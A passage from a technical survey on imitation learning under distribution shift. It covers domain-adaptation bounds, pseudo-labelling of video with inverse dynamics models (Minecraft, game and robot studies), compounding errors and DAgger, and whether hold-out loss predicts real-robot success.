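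Odunlami and colleagues write f(x) for the model's score, the logarithm of the odds it gives to "yes". A positive score means "yes" and a negative score means "no". The Lipschitz constant L is the most that the score can change per unit of distance between inputs. Going from +3 on a synthetic screenshot to −3 on the real version with the darker pixel is a change of 6 over a distance of 1/255. That requires L to be at least 1,530, so a model with L capped at 100 can't do it.

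The correct answer must not change abruptly either. Let f*(x) be the logarithm of the true odds, with its own Lipschitz constant L*, and assume that neither answer ever becomes completely certain. Around each synthetic input x where the model gives the best answer, draw a ball with radius

min(|f(x)| / L, |f*(x)| / L*).

Inside this ball neither the score nor the true log-odds can change sign, so the model gives the best answer. The excess error in deployment is therefore at most the probability that a real input lies outside every ball. With a score of 3, true log-odds of 2 and both constants equal to 100, the radius is 0.02, about five times the distance between the two versions of the screenshot. If every synthetic screenshot had a ball of that size, the excess error would be zero, even though the distributions are singular.

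A developer can cap L during training, but L* is fixed by the task. For a software agent, L* may be very large, since nearly identical dialogue boxes can require different clicks, and this would make the balls around such inputs tiny. Computing the bound also requires knowing for which synthetic inputs the model gives the best answer, but the labels are uncertain and identify these inputs only roughly.

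In a second version of the bound, which again uses the Wasserstein distance W, the excess error is at most proportional to sqrt(a + c/√n + KW), where K combines the steepness of the model with that of the true odds. Capping the model's steepness shrinks the last term but raises a, because the model becomes less able to fit the right answers, so past some point a tighter cap makes the bound worse. Odunlami and colleagues consider this version very pessimistic and prefer the version that uses balls.

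### Adding unlabelled deployment inputs

A developer may be able to record users' screens without knowing the right action for each. These recordings show where deployment inputs lie, which the generator's data can't. *Domain adaptation* is the study of learning from one distribution, the source, for use on another, the target. As *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out, Hoeffding's inequality doesn't hold across the two, so the usual error bound fails and must be replaced.

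The best-known replacement comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a family of yes/no rules and compare how often two of its rules disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. Let G be the largest difference between the two rates over all pairs of rules in the family. With probability at least 1 − d, every rule in the family then satisfies

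target error ≤ source error + G + λ + 4 · sqrt((2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/d)) / m).

The developer calculates G from m unlabelled inputs drawn from each distribution. The number v is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. The term λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the family achieves. The bound doesn't assume covariate shift, but it needs independent draws from both distributions.

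The proof compares the trained rule with the rule that achieves λ, using the same triangle inequality as the comparison of a policy with its labeller. On the target, the trained rule's error is at most the other rule's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate differs by at most G between target and source. On the source, it is at most the sum of the two rules' errors. Together, these inequalities bound the trained rule's target error by its source error + G + λ. The bound's remaining term allows for having estimated G from samples.

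For the opening example, G is at most 20 points if the covered 80% follow the generator's distribution. If some rule in the family is always right, λ is zero, and the bound without its sampling term is 2% + 20% = 22%, only slightly above the worst error of 21.6% found by simple arithmetic. The sampling term can be much larger than that difference. For a simple linear rule on nine measured features, the VC dimension v is 10, and 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each side still leave a term of 20 points at 95% confidence. Ten million from each side reduce it to 2.3 points. A neural network has a far larger VC dimension, which makes the term larger for the same number of inputs.

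G also measures how separable the source and target inputs are. To compute it, one labels the source inputs 0 and the target inputs 1 and finds the rule that best separates them, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also explains. The rule must come from a family built from disagreements between the original rules. If it separates the two samples perfectly, G is 100 points and the bound is uninformative. In the darker-pixel example, G is at its maximum for a family that can read single pixels, but may be close to zero for one that uses only average colours over large areas. Restricting the family therefore has much the same effect as the Lipschitz condition.

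The remaining weakness is that nobody can measure λ without target labels. Suppose an update reassigns a keyboard shortcut needed in 15% of cases. The source error may be 2%, and G is zero because the screens look the same. But any rule must now be wrong on those cases in either the old data or the new, so λ is at least 15%. A developer who assumed that λ was negligible would expect an error of about 2% and could get 17%.

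Having some labelled target data reduces the dependence on G and λ. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues study training that minimises a weighted average of the errors on target and source data, with weight α on the target. This average differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(G + λ). If G + λ is 23 points, a weight of 0.9 reduces the maximum difference to 2.3 points. But a heavy weight on a small target sample makes the result noisier, so the best weight depends on how many target labels there are.

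### Tasks that the data can't distinguish

One standard response to covariate shift is to weight each training example by its density ratio, so that examples more common in deployment than in training count for more. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show that this reweighting isn't safe in general. Some pairs of tasks give the learner exactly the same data, yet reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly harms it on the other.

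In an invented example, a generator produces 90% documents and 10% spreadsheets, while users open 10% spreadsheets and 90% web forms. The learner can choose between two rules for a yes/no decision. The document rule is always right on documents and always wrong on spreadsheets, and the spreadsheet rule is the reverse. The two rules disagree on every web form. Without reweighting, the learner picks the document rule, which has the lower error on the generator's data. With reweighting, documents get zero weight because they never occur in deployment, so the learner picks the spreadsheet rule.

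Reweighting cuts the error in use from 100% to 0% if the spreadsheet rule is right on web forms, but raises it from 10% to 90% if the document rule is right. Covariate shift holds in both cases, and the learner has no evidence favouring either, because the labelled data contain no web forms and the unlabelled web forms have no answers.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* studies assumptions that include a small distance between the two input distributions, which corresponds to a small G, and the existence of a rule with low error on both, which corresponds to a small λ. Odunlami and colleagues cite the paper as proof that covariate shift alone doesn't guarantee success on the target. With the web forms, for example, knowing that an input's correct answer stays the same helps little because nobody has ever seen that answer.

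Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, found that the number of examples needed, labelled and unlabelled together, grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This holds even under strong assumptions about how source and target are related, and even when a small family of rules contains one that is perfect on the target. The number of possible screenshots is extremely large. In some settings, however, most of the examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and the labelled sample needs to be no larger than in ordinary learning.

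Unlabelled data can therefore be more useful under distribution shift than in the theory that assumes no shift, because unlabelled deployment inputs show what kinds of input the system will have to handle, which the labelled data don't show at all.

### Prediction sets without deployment labels

A system could also show uncertainty by giving several possible answers. Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The developer takes labelled examples that weren't used in training, scores each by how little probability the model gave to its correct answer, and finds the cutoff that about 90% of the scores fall at or below. For a new input, the set includes every answer whose score is at or below that cutoff. The guarantee holds for any model, provided the labelled examples are interchangeable with the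 cases in deployment.

*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) examines what can be guaranteed when all the labels come from elsewhere and deployment supplies only inputs. If there are k possible answers, and the predicted set of answers must contain the correct one with probability at least 1 − d however inputs and answers are related in deployment, then in the worst case the set must contain at least (1 − d)k answers on average. With 100 possible answers and a 90% guarantee, that is at least 90 answers.

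The proof uses a deployment in which the correct answer is drawn uniformly at random from 100 possible answers, independently of the input. A set of 20 answers then contains the correct one 20% of the time, and a 90% guarantee requires a set of 90. No model could do well in this deployment, but without labels it is indistinguishable from an easy one with the same inputs. If nothing ties the labelled data to the deployment labels, a method that must keep its guarantee in the random case has to give equally large sets in the easy one.

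Useful sets become possible again under some assumptions about the shift. Under covariate shift with a known density ratio, reweighting the labelled examples restores the guarantee. This result doesn't cover the web forms from the earlier example, because they have no finite density ratio. Doula's method instead uses unlabelled pairs, such as two sensors' recordings of the same scene, and assumes that any harmful shift also changes the model's confidence. A model that is confidently wrong on new inputs could violate this assumption, and Doula acknowledges that shifts which leave such signals unchanged are intrinsically hard to detect without labels.

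### An algorithm that may refuse

The previous results require a method to give an answer for every possible deployment. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, relax this demand. Their algorithm receives labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs, and it may reject them. It has to meet two conditions, each with high probability:

- If it accepts, the classifier that it returns has an error of at most e on the deployment distribution.
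- If the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

The first condition holds for any distribution of deployment inputs, but Klivans and colleagues assume that the training inputs follow a known mathematical distribution, such as the bell-shaped Gaussian. The basic version also assumes that one rule from a chosen family gives the correct answers in both training and deployment. If no rule fits both perfectly, the guaranteed error rises to a constant times λ plus e, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid a term proportional to λ. This method also fails when a shortcut is reassigned.

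Linear rules show how acceptance can work. Suppose the inputs are points in a plane, and the correct answer depends on which side of a line through the centre they fall. The training data fix the line's angle to within one degree either way. All the lines consistent with the training data give the same answers except in two wedges, which together span 4 of the 360 degrees. The algorithm can accept if 1% of the deployment inputs fall in the wedges, because the error in use is then at most about 1%, but it rejects if 30% fall there.

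The guarantee for straight lines holds even when the deployment inputs lie far from the training points, in places the generator never reaches. A straight line can't behave like the perverse classifier, because knowing the line determines the answer on every distant point. The guarantee depends on how much the candidate rules still disagree on the new inputs, and flexible neural networks may disagree on nearly everything outside the training data.

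Klivans and colleagues handle other families by comparing moments, which are averages of products of the inputs' features. Their algorithm rejects if the moments of the deployment inputs differ too much from those of the training distribution, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the labelled data. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match, two polynomials that are close on the training inputs are also close on the deployment inputs. The method covers rules that polynomials can enclose tightly from above and below, including decision trees of limited size on random strings of bits.

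The time needed depends heavily on the family. Every known method for calculating distances such as G takes exponential time even for linear rules, but the new algorithm handles linear rules through the centre in time polynomial in the number of features. For some other families, such as convex regions of a high-dimensional space, certifying a classifier takes far longer than learning one. With 100 features and a fixed accuracy, learning without shift takes about 2^10 steps, while learning with a test for shift takes at least 2^100, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponents.

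The definition also allows an algorithm to reject after a harmless change, such as one darker pixel, as long as it accepts when nothing has changed. None of these certificates applies directly to the systems that imitation developers build, because real screenshots don't follow a Gaussian distribution and policies aren't linear rules.

### What ordinary training does with missing inputs

Odunlami and colleagues prove that the perverse model exists and that synthetic data can't exclude it, but none of these theorems implies that training will find it. Which of the equally good models training produces depends on the network's design, its starting values and the training algorithm, and these may favour models that behave sensibly on new inputs.

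Odunlami and colleagues had to train a model deliberately to make it perverse. On another toy problem, with synthetic and real points in separate regions, they added real points with the wrong labels to the training set. The resulting network came within 0.17 points of the best possible error on synthetic data and within 0.16 points of the worst possible error on real data. A developer who trained only on correct labels would be very unlikely to produce such a network by accident. Among image classifiers that they trained normally, those with lower synthetic error also tended to have lower real error.

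Ordinary training didn't always succeed on the toy problem either. The correct answer depended on which side of a straight boundary a point fell. When the researchers moved the synthetic points along the boundary, both answers stayed in the training data. Many networks still did well on real points after the synthetic and real regions had stopped overlapping, though results varied widely from run to run. When the researchers moved the points across the boundary, one answer gradually disappeared from the training data, and the error on real points jumped to the level of guessing. At one intermediate position, the best runs were as accurate as possible and the worst were no better than chance. Success on the synthetic data did not distinguish the good runs from the bad ones. A policy whose demonstrators never needed to press "Cancel" would be in the same position as the networks whose training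 data was missing one answer.

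## Experiments with actions inferred from unlabelled video

Baker and colleagues ran the founding experiment on learning to act from unlabelled video at large scale. They trained a labeller on 1,962 hours of contractors' Minecraft play, then used it to infer the actions in 70,000 hours of web video. Recording that much labelled play would have cost millions of dollars.

The web video needed heavy filtering. Searches for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" found about 270,000 hours of video, but many videos had the player's face or a channel logo over the picture, or showed other versions of the game. Contractors labelled 8,800 still images as clean or unclean, and a model trained on their labels removed the unclean stretches.

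The labeller predicted key presses with 90.6% accuracy and mouse movements with an R² of 0.97, so its predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in the recorded movements. Both figures come from a test on contractor recordings, the same source as its training data. Web video has no log of key presses or mouse movements, so nobody could run the same test there.

Another experiment by Baker and colleagues gives indirect evidence about the web labels. They trained labellers on increasing amounts of contractor play, used each one to label the same web videos of the early game, and trained a new policy on each set of labels. When the labeller had learned from less than 10 hours of play, the policy crafted nothing. At 50 hours, the policy began to make crafting tables, which unlock most of the game's tools, and beyond 100 hours it improved little or not at all. So the labels on web video were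 good enough to teach a policy, which the 90.6% alone couldn't show. The labeller's accuracy on contractor play kept improving with more data, so the extra accuracy either didn't carry over to web video or made no difference to the policy.

### Three measures of one policy

For the main experiment, they trained a policy with half a billion parameters on the pseudo-labelled video for 30 epochs, or passes through the data. To track its progress, they measured its loss, the quantity that behaviour cloning minimises, on held-out web video with pseudo-labels and on the contractor recordings, which have true labels and had trained the labeller but not the policy. They also had the policy play 2,500 hour-long games and counted what it collected and crafted.

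The loss on web video fell throughout training, but the loss on contractor play began to rise after seven epochs. Baker and colleagues saw no notable fall in how many items the policy collected and crafted, though someone relying on the contractor loss would have expected it to get worse at the game. These counts levelled off about a third of the way through training. They also fine-tuned saved copies of the policy, training them a little further on a narrower dataset of contractors building houses. Copies saved later in the main run generally crafted more after this extra training.

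Neither loss is a reliable estimate of skill, because agreement with pseudo-labels only bounds the true error, and contractors may differ from the people who post videos.

A rising loss also doesn't necessarily mean that the policy is choosing worse actions. Suppose there are two possible actions, and the policy's favourite is right in 90% of cases. If the policy gives its favourite a probability of 80%, the average loss is 0.36. If it gives the same favourites 99%, the loss rises to 0.47, because this measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. But a policy that draws its actions from these probabilities would now choose correctly 89% of the time instead of 74%. Such overconfidence is one possible reason for the Minecraft result.

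The policy also played poorly. It made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors, so its performance on the harder items could not fall much.

### Small and large models

Baker and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they compared models of three sizes, all trained on the pseudo-labelled web video:

| Parameters | Loss on web video | Loss on contractor play | Play before fine-tuning | Play after fine-tuning |
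|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | Worst | Best | Best | Worst |
| 248 million | Middle | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| 500 million | Best | Worst | Worst | Best |

A developer who picked the model with the lowest loss on held-out web video would have chosen the one that initially played worst. The model with the lowest loss on contractor play initially played best, but it came last after all three had trained on house-building.

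Baker and colleagues explain this by a visual difference that may exist between web video and the game engine, which was the same one the contractors had used. Larger models may have fitted the visual quirks of web video more closely, which hurt them in the game, where those quirks were absent. In their account, the larger models had also learned more about how to play, so they did better than the smaller ones once fine-tuning had adjusted them to the game's picture. As evidence, they point out that after a few steps of training on house-building, every model's loss fell quickly on a separate set of contractor recordings, and the larger models now had the lowest loss.

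They call this investigation "not conclusive", and it leaves other explanations open. The house-building data differ from web video in appearance, but also in who is playing, what they are trying to do, and whether the labels are true or guessed. Any of these differences could explain the quick fall in loss. The largest model also trained for 30 epochs and the others for 15, but the order of the two smaller models still reversed despite their equal training time. A cleaner test would change only the appearance, for example by compressing contractor video the way a video site does and measuring the loss again.

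In both the long training run and the comparison of model sizes, a lower loss on web video went with better play after fine-tuning. The loss on contractor play was the better guide to play before fine-tuning. It ranked the three sizes correctly, and during the long training run it began to rise not long before play stopped improving. Three models and one long run are too few to establish a rule, and Baker and colleagues complain that loss didn't consistently track performance, which slowed their progress.

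### Why inverse dynamics models need fewer labels

Morin and colleagues explain why 100 hours of contractor play can be enough to train a useful labeller but not enough to train a useful policy directly. They show that a good labeller leads to a good policy, then argue that a good labeller is easier to learn than a good policy.

The first step uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a distribution q is from the true distribution p:

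D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)).

It is zero when the two are identical. Write π* for the demonstrator's policy and h* for the true inverse function. Let ĥ be the trained labeller and π̂ the policy that results from its labels, given unlimited unlabelled video and perfect training. Then

average of D(π* ‖ π̂) ≤ average of D(h* ‖ ĥ).

The proof multiplies both h* and ĥ by the true probability of the later frame given the earlier one, which gives two joint distributions over the action and the later frame. Their divergence equals the labeller's because the added factor cancels inside the logarithm. Ignoring the later frame turns the joint distributions into π* and π̂, and discarding information can never increase the divergence.

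The policy's divergence can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose players at a junction turn left half the time, and the next frame always shows which way they went. A labeller that gives the true turn a probability of 90% has a divergence of 0.105. When labels are drawn from its probabilities, its mistakes in the two directions cancel, so a policy trained on those labels also turns left half the time and has a divergence of zero. Another labeller might always recognise left turns but give right turns a 20% chance of being left. It also gets 10% of turns wrong on average, but its policy turns left 60% of the time. The labeller's divergence is then 0.112, and the policy's is 0.020.

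For the second step, Morin and colleagues built mazes in which the input is the player's position. Subtracting the earlier position from the later one gives the move, so a linear model can label every step perfectly. A policy has to find the way out, and no linear model managed that. The labeller's advantage over the policy grew with the size of the maze. The labeller also didn't need the goal's location, but when the goal moved, a policy couldn't reach full accuracy without it.

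Morin and colleagues separately tested the effect of randomness on an empty grid, where many routes between opposite corners are equally short. When the demonstrator chose between these routes more randomly, behaviour cloning on a small dataset earned less reward, but a policy trained on inferred actions was much less affected, since every move could still be identified from the two frames, however randomly it was chosen.

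Training on inferred actions beat behaviour cloning by a wide margin in nine of 16 simple video games and brought small gains or none in the other seven. The average advantage was larger in games where the character moves only when the player acts than in games with gravity, momentum or moving platforms.

The right-hand side of the bound averages over the demonstrator's own pairs of frames, so here too what matters is the labeller's error on the video it has to label. Morin and colleagues assume a single source but acknowledge that mixed sources would be more realistic.

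### Labellers that work across games

*D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from one game to many. Fourteen annotators recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games. A labeller trained on many games then inferred the actions in 1,055 hours of YouTube video of twenty games. On six games in its training data, it got between 61% and 86% of key presses right, and on each it beat a labeller trained on that game alone. Average accuracy on these games was 73% when the labeller could use the next tenth of a second of video and 39% when it couldn't, which fits the argument that later frames make the problem easier.

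They also tested the labeller on two games withheld from training. The text reports 63% accuracy on key presses in *Battlefield 6*, a shooter, but the table of results gives 47.75%. (The table lists 63 for vertical mouse movement, so the text may give the figure from the wrong column.) A labeller trained on *Battlefield 6* reached 62%. In *Ogu and the Secret Forest*, a two-dimensional game, accuracy was 28%, more than double the 12% of a labeller trained on that game.

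The predicted mouse movements in *Battlefield 6* also had the wrong size. Their correlation with the real movements was about 0.6, but they were off in scale by a factor of more than three. Players choose their own mouse sensitivity, so the same turn on the screen can come from a small movement of the hand or a large one, and the correct actions for identical frames can differ between players. Correlation ignores scale, so it doesn't detect this difference. The error in scale nearly vanished when Choi and colleagues first gave the labeller a stretch of play with its true actions, but YouTube videos don't come with recorded actions.

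Choi and colleagues report no accuracy figure for the YouTube video itself in their main results, but they do test its usefulness by training models on the game data before teaching them robot tasks. In a set of simulated navigation tests called CANVAS, adding the pseudo-labelled video raised success from 75.3% to 83.3%. In LIBERO, where a simulated arm handles objects, it lowered success from 96.6% to 92.2%, which was still above the 84.8% for a model with no game training. The abstract presents 96.6% and 83.3% together as results of using all the data, but the 96.6% came from the model trained without pseudo-labels.

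Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects depends more on precise human supervision than on a lot of data. Mouse labels with the wrong scale would fit that explanation, but the comparison doesn't separate label errors from the other differences between YouTube video and the annotators' recordings.

Yue, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels to Play*, trained a policy to play simple Roblox games and older MS-DOS titles, using annotators' recordings and public video with actions inferred by a labeller. Their evidence that the inferred labels help is the policy's perplexity on held-out annotated play. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a perfect policy scores 1. A policy trained on a tenth of the true labels scored 1.40 at best, and one also trained on the pseudo-labelled video scored 1.08. A policy trained on all the true labels did better still, and Yue and colleagues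 attribute the remaining gap to the quality of the inferred labels and to differences between the sources. The pseudo-labels were useful, but the paper reports no accuracy for the labeller on any data, so we can't tell how many were right.

Yue and colleagues judged the policy's play by watching it, and they had learned from experience not to rely on offline scores. An early version of the policy received its previous actions as inputs. People often hold a key down for many frames, so the policy could predict the action in most frames by repeating the previous one. It scored well offline but played poorly until they hid the previous actions from it.

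They also found a large shift between training and use and traced it to two differences in the images. The training video was compressed but the live game's picture was not, and images were shrunk by one method for training and another during play. They fixed this by varying the compression during training and using the same resizing method in both places. Held-out data from the compressed recordings would not have contained either difference. The finding makes it more plausible that appearance also mattered in Minecraft, but it is not evidence of what the Minecraft models had learned.

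### Reviewing labels on web tutorials

People can still check labels on web video by watching it, as reviewers did for the software agent of Lu and colleagues. On ten YouTube tutorials new to the labeller, reviewers estimated that it found about 70% of the actions. It found about the same share in held-out recordings with a log, so the change of source didn't noticeably affect how many actions it missed, although ten videos are a small sample.

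In their blinded review of 500 inferred actions, reviewers accepted 65.8% overall, but the rate varied widely by type of action. They accepted 74% of scrolls, 71% of clicks and 67% of typed text, but only about 36% of single key presses and 37% of drags. The sample contained just 22 drags, so the margin of error for drags is 29 percentage points by Hoeffding's inequality. If the rates for finding and describing actions hold across the whole collection, roughly half of the actions in the videos received a label that reviewers would accept.

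Reviewers approved any action that would plausibly have produced the change on screen, and often several actions would. For example, a presenter may have saved a file with a keyboard shortcut where the labeller inferred a button click. An approved label therefore doesn't prove what the presenter did, though this hardly matters for training a policy, since either action works.

Even with labels of this quality, more video helped. The first half of the video raised the agent's score by 4 points on both AgentNetBench and OSWorld-Verified, and the second half added 1.2 and 2.4 points, respectively. Some of the gain may come from the reasons GPT-5 wrote for each action, because Lu and colleagues added or removed these together with the video.

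### Labels for generated robot video

Actions inferred from generated video have no accuracy in the ordinary sense, because no robot made the movements and there are no true actions to compare them with. A developer can only ask whether a real robot carrying out the inferred actions would move like the robot in the video. Nvidia's humanoid model used data of this kind, as did DreamGen, a 2025 system that *StableIDM* (Li, Jing and colleagues, 2026) cites as a typical example of generating robot demonstrations and labelling them afterwards.

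Li and colleagues tested their own labeller on recordings of real robots, where the true joint positions are known. They call it an inverse dynamics model, but it uses only the current and earlier frames, so it isn't one in the strict sense. Its average error, on a scale adjusted for each joint's normal range of movement, was 0.142 when the visible arm filled more than 15% of the picture and 0.493 when it filled less. Three older labellers also became between three and four times worse. Yet the share of the new labeller's predictions within a strict tolerance barely changed, from 28.6% to 30.7%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the problem.

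Li and colleagues had a robot carry out actions inferred from generated video and measured whether it completed its task. They report 11.5% more successful grasps with their labeller. This experiment tests the video generator and the labeller together. If the robot misses the object, the video may have shown an impossible movement, or the labeller may have inferred the wrong actions.

Training on actions inferred from video can greatly raise a robot's success rate. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* describes RoboTryOn, a system that turns a video of a person doing a task into a video of a robot doing it. A labeller trained on teleoperated recordings then infers the actions. On seven tasks with no teleoperated demonstrations, adding this data raised the average success rate of two robots from 2.1% to 60.0%, with 28 trials per task on each robot.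 Two other methods convert the person's hand poses directly into robot actions, and the better one reached about 8%. RoboTryOn's gain would be very unlikely if most of the inferred actions were wrong.

The results were weakest for tasks that require two arms, with success rates of 63% on one robot and 29% on the other. All the teleoperated recordings showed one-armed tasks, so the labeller was never trained on two-armed tasks with known actions. Its labels may have been worse for two-armed tasks, but these tasks are also harder for a policy to learn. Having the robot replay the inferred actions directly, with no policy involved, could separate these causes. Li and colleagues ran such replay tests on real robots, and their labeller raised the average success rate by 9.7%.

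## Experiments that compare hold-out error with success in action

Even a policy trained on correct labels can do well on held-out demonstrations and fail when it acts. Demonstrations contain only the situations the demonstrators got into, but a policy's own actions affect what it sees next. A mistake can lead to a situation no demonstrator faced, where the policy has no example to copy and will probably make another mistake. The policy therefore creates its own distribution shift, even in the same room and with the same equipment the demonstrators used.

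### How mistakes compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the loss from such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation. Let ε be the error that a hold-out estimates, the chance, averaged over the steps, that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator in situations the demonstrator reached.

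Now start the policy and the demonstrator in the same situation, with the same luck. Their runs are identical until the policy first picks a different action. The chance that this ever happens is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is Tε. If it does happen, the policy can lose at most 1 on each of the T steps. Therefore

extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 mistakes per run. If the policy instead answered 100 questions and no answer affected a later question, it would make Tε = 0.1 mistakes on average. The hold-out error is 0.1% in both cases.

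*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that some tasks reach the quadratic bound. Suppose a policy gets the first step wrong 10% of the time and makes no other errors in the demonstrator's situations, but a wrong first step makes every later step wrong too. Its error in the demonstrator's situations, averaged over 100 steps, is 0.1%, yet a tenth of its runs consist of 100 mistakes, so it averages 10 mistakes per run. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps and the policy still never recovers, it averages 4.9 mistakes per run. About 90% of the runs are then flawless, and the others contain about 51 mistakes each.

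The cost is much lower when mistakes are easy to correct. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the policy's extra cost is at most uT times its error, if the error is measured in situations the policy itself reaches. For a car that drifts slightly within its lane, u is small because a good driver can steer back. For a car beside a cliff, u may be as large as the remaining cost of the run. If u is 1 and the policy's error in its own situations is also 0.001, the bound falls from 10 mistakes to 0.1. A hold-out of demonstrations doesn't measure that error, because the policy has to act to reach those situations.

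### Collecting labels where the policy goes

Ross and colleagues built a training method on this idea and called it DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

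In early rounds, the demonstrator may take control part of the time, because a poor policy would otherwise fill the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach. At the end, the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation.

The theorem guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the trained policies has an extra cost of at most a constant plus uT times the smallest average error that any single policy could achieve on all the situations collected. This version of the theorem assumes unlimited runs in each round and a loss function with a single, well-defined minimum, which neural networks generally lack. In practice, DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

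DAgger needs a demonstrator who can keep labelling the states the policy reaches with the correct actions. In driving, this means judging how to steer while the policy controls the car, without feeling how the car would respond. An inverse dynamics model can't replace the demonstrator, because it infers the action that was taken, not the one that would have been right. More web video doesn't solve the problem either, unless it shows people making the policy's mistakes and then correcting them.

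### When behaviour cloning avoids the quadratic cost

The worst case is not the usual case. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, divide imitation problems into three regimes:

- **Easy:** the policy is flexible enough to match the demonstrator exactly. With enough data ε falls to zero, and T²ε falls with it.
- **Goldilocks:** the policy can't match the demonstrator exactly, but the demonstrator at least occasionally visits every situation that the policy reaches.
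- **Hard:** the policy can't match the demonstrator and also reaches situations that the demonstrator never visits. In the worst case, only further help from the demonstrator avoids the quadratic cost.

In the Goldilocks regime, if the policy reaches no situation more than C times as often as the demonstrator does, the extra cost of behaviour cloning is at most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller. C limits a density ratio, as M did for a generator that covers deployment. With C = 5 and u = 1, the earlier example gives a bound of 0.5 mistakes. Spencer and colleagues also show that a good simulator can remove the factor C without new labels, because it shows which situations the policy reaches.

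They found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on the benchmarks then common in imitation research, and concluded that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime. Good scores on them are weak evidence about harder tasks such as driving. A driving policy that receives its previous action as an input can learn just to repeat it, as the video-game policy of Yue and colleagues did. If such a policy brakes by mistake, that action becomes an input to its next decision, and the car keeps braking.

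Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, reproduced this failure in a simple game. One of five levers is correct throughout each round. The demonstrator knows which one and usually pulls it, while the policy must infer it from a signal after each pull that is sometimes false. In some versions of the game, the cloned policy picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, so it was right only a fifth of the time even after 2,000 pulls. The previous pull is strong evidence about the correct lever in the demonstrations, because the demonstrator knew the answer, but in use the policy's first pull is only a guess. Policies trained on their own runs matched the demonstrator wherever the signal contained any information. Cloning also succeeded in some versions, but a small change in the game's settings could make it fail.

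In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that, under broader conditions than earlier theory suggested, behaviour cloning can avoid a loss that grows quadratically with the run length T. The earlier derivation got one factor of T from adding up the chances of a mistake at each step. Foster and colleagues instead use the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run. The extra loss is at most this chance times R, the most that a run can lose in total, which is 1 for a task that either succeeds or fails.

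They then show that training with the usual logarithmic loss makes the chance of any departure small, however long the task is. With n demonstrations and N candidate policies, the extra cost is, with probability at least 1 − d, at most

8R · ln(2N/d) / n.

For a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and d = 0.05, the bound is 0.014, so the policy's success rate is at most 1.4 percentage points below the demonstrator's, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. If the policy can lose up to 1 unit of reward at every step, R equals the number of steps, T, and the bound grows linearly with T.

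The proof requires a demonstrator who never acts at random and a set of candidates that includes a perfect copy of that demonstrator. If the policy uses a separate rule for each step, instead of the same parameters throughout as nearly all modern systems do, N grows so fast that the bound again becomes quadratic in the task's length. If the demonstrator acts at random, the number of demonstrations needed may also grow with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the policies' shortfall didn't grow with the length of the run.

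This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, whose bound limits how much performance a policy can lose at a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead calculate how far training can reduce the probability of an error anywhere in a run. A developer could apply their idea to a hold-out by counting the demonstrations in which the policy departs from the demonstrator's actions at least once. If it departed in 2% of them, its success rate could be at most 2 percentage points below the demonstrator's, apart from sampling error, as long as runs in use start under the same conditions as the demonstrations and the environment responds to actions in the same way. This might work for an agent that chooses among a few buttons. But a robot's joint angles are continuous, so its policy never matches the demonstrator exactly, and every demonstration would count as a departure. Robot developers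 therefore measure the distance between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's, and they need experiments to find out whether that distance predicts success.

### An arm that often didn't start

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared hold-out error with success in action on a low-cost robot arm. The arm had to pick up a green ball placed among two red ones and drop it in a basket. An operator recorded 225 demonstrations by remote control in nine batches. Cowling held out 25 of them, spread across the batches, so the test data came from the same source as the training data.

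He trained policies from four families on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 of the remaining demonstrations. ACT and Diffusion Policy learn from the demonstrations alone, while SmolVLA and π0.5 start from models that others had already trained on much more data. He also trained Diffusion Policy on recordings trimmed to remove the idle time before the operator's first movement. The main analysis covers 82 checkpoints (saved copies of policies) and 930 rollouts (runs in which a policy controls the arm).

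For each checkpoint, Cowling measured the average difference between the predicted and demonstrated joint positions on the hold-out. He compared this action error with success on the robot by rank correlation, which is −1 if the checkpoint with the lowest error always succeeds most often, and so on down the list. The results within each family were:

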